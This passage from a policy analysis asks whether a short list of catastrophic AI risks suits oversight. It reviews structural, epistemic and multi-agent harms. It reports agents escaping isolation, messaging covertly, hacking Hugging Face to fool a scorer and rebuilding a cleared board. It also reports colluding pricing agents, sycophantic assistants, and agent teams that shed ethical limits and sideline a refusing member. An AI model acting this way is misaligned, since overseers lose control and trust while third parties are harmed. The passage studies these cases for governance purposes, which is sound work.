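| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

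The figure for manipulation is misleading because nearly all of those questions concern bias or "hallucination" (stating falsehoods as fact). Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and a wrong answer to an exam question is not manipulation. Only about 0.3% of the questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The figure for loss of control is also too high, because 813 of its 844 questions concern "misalignment", and most of these test knowledge of ethical theories.

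These results suggest that drafters did not choose whatever was easiest to measure. Prandi and colleagues found more than 56,000 questions on discriminatory bias, yet the EU's drafters removed it from the compulsory list. The drafters kept loss of control, even though the study found no questions on three of the abilities most closely connected with it.

The study covers only a small part of testing, however. Developers also use specialised and often confidential tests, some run by outside groups such as METR. The researchers' survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used a SecureBio benchmark that was not among the six analysed. The count of 17 questions is therefore a poor measure of how thoroughly those companies test for biological risks. The availability of these specialised tests may still have influenced the lists. The EU's drafters also accepted risks for which a company could reasonably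 develop a test later, which is a much easier condition to meet than already having one.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five company frameworks with international risk-management standards. The frameworks tend to start from a fixed list of risks, whereas the standards describe a procedure for finding them. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable. Meta's 2025 criteria were otherwise almost the same but did not require measurability, and Meta still left manipulation out. The difficulty of measuring manipulation therefore cannot be the whole reason for its omission.

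A sociological reading of the gap between lists and benchmarks is less charitable. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes how organisations conform to "rationalized myths" about what a proper organisation looks like. "Decoupling" occurs when they adopt the expected structure but work as before. An AI company might list loss of control because regulators and peers expect it to, while its researchers keep measuring exam performance. The benchmark results are consistent with this, but only the companies' private tests could confirm it.

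### Why manipulation fares differently

Manipulation is the hardest category to explain by any single cause. The EU and California had equally thin evidence of harm and equally limited tests, yet only the EU made the category compulsory. The explanation that the lists follow industry preference fails most clearly here, because the EU's final Code kept manipulation three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

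Imitation explains the lists better if the texts belong to two families, because each group of drafters could copy respectable predecessors and still arrive at a different list. The American state laws resemble the definition in Biden's executive order, which omitted manipulation. The EU's drafters worked from a law whose recitals mention disinformation, and consulted the G7 code, which also mentions it.

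Existing institutions then reinforced the difference. Beckert argues that the pressures that make institutions alike can also keep them different, because new models have to fit into entrenched arrangements. The EU already regulated online platforms, and its definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole. American legislators had to account for strong constitutional protection for political speech and inherited a measure of catastrophe based on deaths and dollar losses.

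This account also predicts that American lawmakers who start from the state laws will leave manipulation out again. The draft Great American AI Act is an early test. It builds on the same core elements as the state bills, according to CSIS, and it omits manipulation.

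## Why do structural and epistemic harms fall outside the list?

The categories on the short list start from what someone does with a model or what a model does by itself. Structural and epistemic harms can be serious without a wrongdoer or a malfunction. Structural risks come from the way AI changes incentives, institutions or the distribution of power. Epistemic harms damage people's ability to form true beliefs and reason together. Shevlane and colleagues and Anthropic both deliberately left structural risks out of their early lists in 2023.

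### Misuse, accidents and structure

The argument against sorting risks this way predates the list. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that analysts usually divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, so the obvious remedies are to restrain the person who misused the technology or to make the engineers more careful.

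Their example of what this misses is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which pushed governments that were mostly acting defensively into a general war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the railways helped to cause the war even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

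AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. Deterrence depends on each side knowing that the other could strike back after an attack. If AI helped a state track its rival's submarines and missiles, the rival might fear losing them and escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. Any fighting that followed need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it was.

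Pressures on developers can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

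One rough test for structural risk is whether the danger would remain if one person or company behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set off the slide.

The Uber crash also shows why structural risk is hard to put on a list. The crash was a technical accident, a bad decision and a result of commercial pressure, and many disasters have a similar mix of causes. "Structural" may therefore describe part of almost every explanation rather than a separate class of harm. This doesn't undermine Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument, since they wanted to add a perspective to the other two, but a law that simply named "structural risk" would give a developer little idea of what to test.

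### Small harms that add up

Later writers have described more specific routes from structural change to catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a single superintelligent system causes sudden and irreversible disaster. A standard example is an AI told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to make more of them. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

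Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to explain how this could happen. A local problem spreads through connected systems, other problems amplify it, and eventually the whole system passes a tipping point. In her example, set in 2040, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Distrust makes it harder to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

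The attack that starts this collapse is on the short list. A developer that kept its model from helping the attackers might prevent the disaster that day. But the weakened institutions would remain, and a later pandemic or financial crisis unrelated to AI might have much the same effect. The list covers several of the shocks in the scenario, but not most of the changes that make them so destructive.

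Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which began as an outbreak in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The example supports her claim that shocks spread quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most economies did recover from the pandemic. She also mentions a more modest version of the idea, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that need not be existential. That version is easier to defend and serious enough to matter for oversight.

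*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues on sociological grounds that accounts like Kasirzadeh's include only the feedback that makes risks worse. People also notice what is happening to them and organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. Countries also differ, and the EU's stronger social protection might help it absorb job losses that would cause serious unrest elsewhere. Jedlička therefore expects many possible futures, some of which would reverse the trends Kasirzadeh describes.

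Jedlička is right that Kasirzadeh's scenario gives people little power to change course. When citizens resist surveillance, for example, their governments respond with more of it. But he overstates the point when he writes that all the feedback in her account is harmful. She allows for local recoveries and leaves open when stabilising forces could no longer contain a crisis. Jedlička himself accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

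He also doesn't think resistance would make the transition safe. He uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause, whether or not the AI arrives. People whose livelihoods depend on AI might form one political bloc, and people who had lost their jobs or autonomy might form another. A violent conflict between them would be a harm from AI that no test of a model could predict.

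Prediction is a problem for Kasirzadeh too. She acknowledges the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, but replies that the complexity reflects reality and should guide monitoring. She proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators look for systemic risk, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. Knowing when to act would be difficult. A company can set a threshold for how well a model writes malicious code, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how much distrust or unemployment a society can bear. Kasirzadeh leaves the search for warning signs to future research.

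### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors described a slower process in 2025, which they called "gradual disempowerment". It needs no final shock. Their starting point is that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they could not function without people's work and cooperation. AI could remove that dependence in several steps:

- Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better, and people lose both their wages and their say in economic decisions.
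- Governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour have less reason to listen to them.
- AI produces more of what people read, watch and discuss, which changes what they value and makes it harder for them to organise.
- Each change speeds up the others, until people can no longer reverse them.

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough, because every step might seem sensible to whoever takes it and each system might do exactly what its owner asks. The outcome would resemble loss of control, even though no single model had escaped human control.

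*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) adds an earlier stage. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If those who use assistants are more productive but leave important judgements to the AI, a growing share of work may reflect values that the people involved do not hold.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people who lose their wages could still own capital, which AI could invest for them, and that governments could tax any income AI systems earned. As long as people had most of the money, they would also decide which cultural products succeeded. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have particularly good reasons to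 keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it.

Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of the theory depend on misaligned AI or end with a small elite in charge. He guesses that a world where AI is technically aligned but all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks a gradual problem leaves more time to respond.

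Defenders of the theory reply that ownership and taxation both depend on the state, and a state that no longer needs its citizens may not reliably protect their income. People can also keep formal authority after losing real control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king has no say over how much they collect. Similarly, an AI system that runs a ministry might serve the ministry's interests while the minister signs whatever it produces.

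The comparison with monarchy also supports the sceptics. One English king was executed and another was deposed before their successors accepted a mostly ceremonial role. This suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing control and fight back, though they may still lose.

Davidson tried to build the best case for the theory and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who profit from handing control to AI adopt beliefs that justify it, and those who refuse fall behind. No AI has to seek power for this to happen, but AI systems would have to remain somewhat misaligned for years. Davidson doubts that they would, because millions of them would be working on the problem.

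This dispute makes little difference to the list. Whether power passes to AI systems or to a small elite, most people would lose their influence without any weapon, cyberattack or escaped model. The argument that a gradual problem leaves time to respond is also weaker than it seems, because by the time the pattern is clear, the people with the strongest reasons to object might have lost the jobs and votes that gave them leverage.

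### Seizing power with AI

In 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed a more deliberate route to the same kind of elite rule, in which AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could otherwise stop a seizure of power by refusing to cooperate.

This could happen in several ways. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey one leader and ignore the law. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into models that governments and armies later adopt. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or cyber offence.

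One reason for doubt is that the plotters' opponents, including courts, legislatures, rival companies and loyal officers, could also use AI to detect a plot and organise against it. Whether this would be enough depends largely on timing. If automated research put one company far ahead of its rivals, its leaders might have a decisive advantage for a while. The opponents might also be relying on AI systems with hidden loyalties without knowing it.

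The plotters would have few people left to supervise the AI once it had replaced those who might have refused. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power it had helped them take. An attempted coup might therefore end in loss of control, which is on the list.

Unlike gradual disempowerment, a coup has identifiable culprits and would fit easily under misuse, so it is missing from the list for other reasons. In the US states, a model that helps its developer's leaders take over has not evaded anyone's control, and a bloodless takeover might not reach the thresholds for deaths or damage. In the EU, the risk must first pass the Code's test for other systemic risks, and it is doubtful whether it spreads along the value chain as the test requires.

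The usual safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse would not help much either, because they mostly assume that the wrongdoer is a customer or an intruder whom the company wants to stop. Here the wrongdoer might run the company, or be a government that buys from it. Refusal training and customer checks offer little protection against the people who decide how to train the model and whom to sell it to.

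### What the listed risks have in common

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* makes it possible to compare these risks more systematically. It rates six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions:

- Intent: whether someone means to cause harm.
- Competency: whether the harm comes from what a model can do or from its failures.
- Entity: whether humans or AI systems cause it.
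- Polarity: whether it comes from a single agent or from several interacting.
- Linearity: whether it follows a direct chain of events or involves feedback and cascades.
- Reach: whether it stays mainly with those involved ("internalized") or spills over to others ("externalized").
- Order: whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of some earlier effect.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
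|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent in the summary, variable in the text | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalized | First in the summary, variable in the text |
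| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalized | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Second |

The first three rows are the risks that leading developers already test for, and they match on five of the seven dimensions. In all three, a single capable system can lead to harm through a fairly direct chain of events. In the CBRN case, a model helps someone make a weapon, that person releases it, and people die. A developer can try to break the chain early by limiting what the model knows or having it refuse the request.

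Gradual loss of control does not fit this pattern. It arises from many systems and people at once, works through feedback, and needs no intention to harm. Chin describes one version in which capable AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford to live. The danger comes from the same general ability that makes the model useful, so a developer could remove it only by making a worse product. Most of the protection would have to come later, from how society introduces AI and supports people who lose their work.

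This helps explain why oversight of frontier models concentrates on the first three rows. A company can test a model, set a threshold and add safeguards before release. These steps suit a danger that starts with one model, but they would do little about geopolitical risk, where an AI race raises tension between states and an unrelated event starts a war. That case closely resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's railway example.

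However, the table's neat pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Chin chose the last three risks partly because they had distinct combinations of ratings, so some of the contrast comes from the selection. The ratings also depend on judgement. The claim that the effects of a CBRN attack are "internalized", for instance, is hard to accept, since a pandemic would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack.

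Chin did not rate manipulation. Like the CBRN case, an influence operation is intentional and may use only one model. But its worst effects, such as a disputed election or a loss of trust in institutions, come indirectly, through the reactions of millions of people. Manipulation would probably fall between the two groups, which may be one reason it appears on some lists and not on others.

### Harm to knowledge without a manipulator

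According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the first draft of the EU Code counted loss of trust in the media and homogenised knowledge as manipulation. The final definition requires "strategic distortion", and both harms can occur without it.

If millions of people asked the same few AI models about a disputed scientific question, the answers would be much alike, even if they were honest and reasonably accurate. Over time, fewer people would come across an unpopular theory that later turned out to be right. People who asked a model to judge every argument might also get out of practice at judging arguments themselves. Both effects would make people less able to discover their mistakes, even though nobody had manipulated them.

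Loss of trust is a less clear-cut case, because deliberate fakes may well start it. The damage can then spread far beyond the people the fakes deceive, because someone who has learned to doubt every recording will doubt the genuine ones too. Kasirzadeh describes how synthetic content that passes for real could weaken the institutions people rely on to check facts. It could also weaken private trust, for example if a message from a relative might equally be a forgery.

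Chin mentions harms of this kind only briefly, under geopolitical risk. An AI system might change people's beliefs as a side effect of some other task because nobody told it not to. A divide could also grow between people who still reason for themselves and a majority who leave their reasoning to machines.

The EU's drafters made the category easier to test by narrowing it. Testers can measure whether a model can persuade or deceive someone. It is much harder to say how similar people's opinions should be, or how similar they would have been without AI, since schools and newspapers have long spread the same ideas to large numbers of people. Some loss of trust in a source may even be healthy if the source did not deserve that trust.

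But the narrow definition also leaves out sycophancy, a problem that developers could address. AI models often tell users what they want to hear, which can happen because training rewards answers that people like. Users can end up with false beliefs even if neither they nor the developer planned to distort anything, and it would be a stretch to call the result strategic.

### Evidence from conversations, clinics and experiments

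Sharma and colleagues looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment. The team rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, using an analysis tool that protects users' privacy.

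They explain the difference using someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort a belief by persuading this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might distort a value judgement by pressing the person to rank economic needs above a forest that they care about. Or it might distort an action by drafting a public comment that fails to express what the person thinks.

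Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which made the other problems more likely. Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases daily.

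The assistant confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. Some users asked it to write romantic messages for them over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send them with little or no change. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a conversation seldom reveals what a user did afterwards. But they found some cases where people had acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had supported. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, since the mix of people submitting ratings may have changed.

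Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. In a separate test, a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering response. A company that trains its assistant on users' immediate approval could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. Competition for satisfied users is a structural cause of this epistemic harm because it rewards the behaviour.

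Other studies have measured reliance on AI more directly, and the section on human autonomy in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* draws on two of them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It compared only procedures done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

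The drop suggests that the doctors had become less attentive or less skilled when they worked alone, but the study was observational, so differences in the patients or the workload could explain part of it. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who can no longer navigate by the stars lose little if they have GPS. Losing some of the ability to spot growths matters more, because doctors still need it when the AI is unavailable.

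The second study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), was a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged, which took extra effort. People with favourable attitudes to AI also missed more errors than sceptics did. Human review may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it appears, particularly where reviewers are busy and trust the system.

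All three studies concern individuals over fairly short periods. They provide little evidence on whether a whole society is becoming more uniform in its opinions or less able to correct its mistakes, which would be much harder to test because almost everyone now lives alongside AI. They do suggest that a developer could look through records of real conversations, or run follow-up studies of users, for cases where an assistant simply agrees with a vulnerable person for weeks.

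## Does the list cover harms that arise between AI systems?

The short list covers harms between AI systems fairly well when one developer's agents get out of control together. It covers them poorly when agents with different owners each do what their owner wants and the combined result is harmful. Tests have a similar gap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact with one another.

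### Why the risks do not simply add up

A second AI reviewer may add less protection than it seems to, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If two reviewers each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same error only once in a hundred cases. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three agents working together in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if the agents' errors were independent.

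A group of AI agents can also do harm that is not visible in any one agent's work. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. A safeguard that judged each task separately would have had little reason to block any of them.

Hammond and colleagues divide failures between AI agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete or work separately.

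They also describe seven factors that can lead to these failures. Agents may have private information, or be unable to make promises that others can trust. Small changes in a network can alter the behaviour of the whole group, and agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops. Competition may favour undesirable behaviour. A group may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has. Groups of agents also have new weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

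Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrate the first two kinds of failure. In the first experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups built on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

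In the second experiment, researchers asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With each of two older models, most of the 120 runs ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Each agent was following a reasonable instruction, and the conflict arose from the combination of those instructions.

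### Two sellers and one price

Collusion is easiest to see in a market. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a simple model with two sellers. The first seller's daily sales are

*Q*<sub>1</sub> = *a* − *b* × *p*<sub>1</sub> + *d* × *p*<sub>2</sub>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is its own price and *p*<sub>2</sub> is its rival's. A seller loses customers when it raises its price and gains some when its rival does. If each unit costs *c* to supply, the competitive price is (*a* + *bc*) / (2*b* − *d*). At that price, neither seller can earn more that day by changing its price alone.

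Suppose *a* is 100, *b* is 2, *d* is 1 and each unit costs $10. The competitive price is then 120 / 3, or $40. Each seller sells 60 units a day and earns $1,800. A tester could check one pricing agent by fixing the rival's price at $40. The agent's best choice is also $40, so a competent agent passes.

Suppose two such agents set prices every day and settle at $48.80, 22% above $40. Each sells 51.2 units and earns about $1,987 a day. An agent that cut its price to $40 would earn $2,064 that day, a gain of $77. But if its rival then returned to $40 for good, both would earn $1,800 a day, $187 less than before. An agent that values tomorrow's profit at least 29% as much as today's therefore does better by keeping its price at $48.80. Neither agent has malfunctioned, and they need not have exchanged any messages.

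The 22% comes from experiments that Keppo and colleagues ran with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. In one-round tests, the agents came within 5% of the prices that theory predicts. In repeated play, the result depended on who else was in the market:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
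| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Testing a single agent could not have produced these figures. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when agents differ, as they usually would in real markets. Anthropic found collusion easier to produce. In its pricing game with three to eight agents, those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The two teams used different models and markets, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

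Overcharging is a matter for competition authorities, not a catastrophe, but interactions between AI systems could also cause much more serious harm. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which AI agents ran eight countries. All five models tested escalated to some degree, even when conditions were neutral at the start and peaceful options were available.

### A team that behaves worse than its members

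Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether well-behaved agents would correct one another. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team built on the same model. Ten tasks involved giving business advice and were based on real cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two involved writing software, such as a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

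On average, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the business proposals from 1 to 7 against principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. This was partly because single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed the refusals.

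The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents working on a narrow part of a task lost sight of the ethical limits that applied to the whole task, and when one agent refused to help, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. The researchers designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary work. Still, a developer that tested only the single agent would have expected the team to behave better than it did.

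### Where the EU Code places the problem

The EU Code mentions all three kinds of failure. Besides collusion, its list of propensities includes "mis-coordination or conflict" with other AI systems. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, a further list of sources of risk includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems", but none of these is a specified risk.

Whether a harm between AI systems falls under one of the four listed risks affects what a company must test. Suppose a developer finds that copies of its model readily cover for one another. If it plans to use some copies to supervise others, the finding bears directly on loss of control, which it must assess anyway. But it would have to assess the danger that trading agents at competing banks might all sell at once only if it identified that danger in its own search for other risks.

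The Code's safety chapter also applies to models, not to the AI systems that companies build with them, though signatories should consider the foreseeable "system architecture". A developer can foresee and test a team of its own agents, but testing how they will behave among other companies' agents is much harder, especially if those companies' models are not yet public.

Developers publish few tests of either situation. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, looked at system cards, where developers report a model's test results. In August 2026 he found only one card with basic tests of multi-agent capabilities, apart from results on Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition.

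### The break-in at Hugging Face

Early accounts attributed the July 2026 break-in to a single agent. The OECD's incident database entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), attributes it to "an autonomous AI agent". A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the number of agents involved at about 700.

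OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. Much of their effort went into getting around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place.

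The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed work further down. Agents invented rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions, and some began to sign their messages after cases of mistaken identity. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, occasionally under pressure from agents that acted as recruiters. But agents also sometimes duplicated work or undid one another's changes.

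Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some time before the attack, more than 90% joined in. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their "peers". At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong.

These findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they called "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They could not run their own tests on the main model involved, and they were unsure how much the coordination had helped or distracted the agents.

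### Cyber offence or loss of control?

Cyber offence covers what the agents did. The EU definition includes the scaling of attacks, and OpenAI was already testing for this risk when the break-in happened. But the test was meant to measure each agent separately. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. A team of 45 coordinating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents working independently found 21. But the team processed about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient.

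The attack fits the loss of control category in that nobody ordered it. But the EU definition concerns people's ability to direct, modify or shut down "a model", in the singular. OpenAI could presumably have stopped any one of the agents, but the others would have kept that agent's messages and continued. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

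Neither category draws attention to how bad behaviour spreads from agent to agent. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) compare this spread to an epidemic, in which one agent's rare deviation infects others that would not have started it themselves. Across 20 scenarios, the agents they tested took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of cases on normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% when given another agent's unfinished unsafe work to continue. The second rate was higher than when the researchers asked outright for the same harmful action.

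The researchers had produced the unsafe work artificially and did not observe it spreading through a chain of agents. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model can look safe in an ordinary test and still be easily influenced by other agents.

### Are the existing categories broad enough?

A defender of the list could reply that it needs no new category. Experts had already placed the break-in under two existing categories, and Wu and colleagues themselves use the phrase "collective loss of control". The Code's glossary defines a model to include all the versions that together create a risk, so a company could hardly argue that a group of related agents falls outside the definition. A hospital's patients are in the same danger whether one agent or 700 attack its computers. On this view, interaction is one way the listed harms can arise, so a separate category would overlap with all the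 others.

This reply is convincing for the break-in. The list already covered the danger, but there was no test of many agents together, including how they respond to one another's misconduct. A developer can run such tests under the existing headings.

EU law may not have required them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the relevant duties begin when a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the break-in. The article is about a separate episode, in which OpenAI's agents used a public wiki to communicate. The existing monitoring missed that episode, and outside researchers discovered it.

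The reply works less well for the two sellers. Both owners can switch off their agents whenever they like, but neither wants to because both are making more money. The case also involves no weapon, cyberattack or campaign to mislead anyone. If agents run by rival banks or armies caused a disaster in a similar way, every developer involved might be able to show that its own model had passed the tests for all four risks.

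## Is a short list of catastrophic risks the right basis for oversight?

Leaving a harm off the short list does little damage if other rules address it. Two recent studies of AI laws and policies suggest that other rules often cover privacy but seldom cover concentration of power or multi-agent risk. In a third study, 272 experts rated how severe they expected various AI risks to be. Their ratings support most of the list, but several unlisted risks scored about as high.

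### What existing rules cover

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents against a standard set of 24 AI risks. The documents came from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. They most often covered security flaws in AI systems, governance failures, unreliable systems, privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often covered the welfare of AI systems, multi-agent risk, the devaluation of human work and creativity, concentration of power, and environmental harm.

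None of the four risks on the short list is in the leading group. The security entry covers attacks on AI systems, while cyber offence means using AI systems to carry out attacks. More documents in the archive deal with privacy than with bioweapons. The short list therefore belongs to the rules for frontier models, which are only one part of AI governance.

The project's researchers suggest that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is and how easily it fits existing regulatory concepts. Legislators could adapt wording from privacy laws, which have existed for decades, but they had no similar model for harm that arises between AI agents.

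The ranking is only a rough guide. Most of the documents are from the US federal government, many are only proposals, and the count gives a proposal the same weight as a law in force. The language model also tends to label a document as covering a risk when it merely contains language about governance. CSET, a partner in the project, describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and a fuller validation is still under way. However, the model's tendency to overstate coverage makes the low scores more convincing, because multi-agent risk and concentration of power ranked near the bottom despite it.

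A smaller study, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), scored 21 prominent instruments relevant to frontier AI, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several company frameworks, on 29 risks. The average score was 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 means that the instrument does not mention the risk, 1 that it only mentions it, 2 that it contains specific provisions, and 3 that some form of enforcement backs those provisions.

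| Group of risks | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information and epistemic | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

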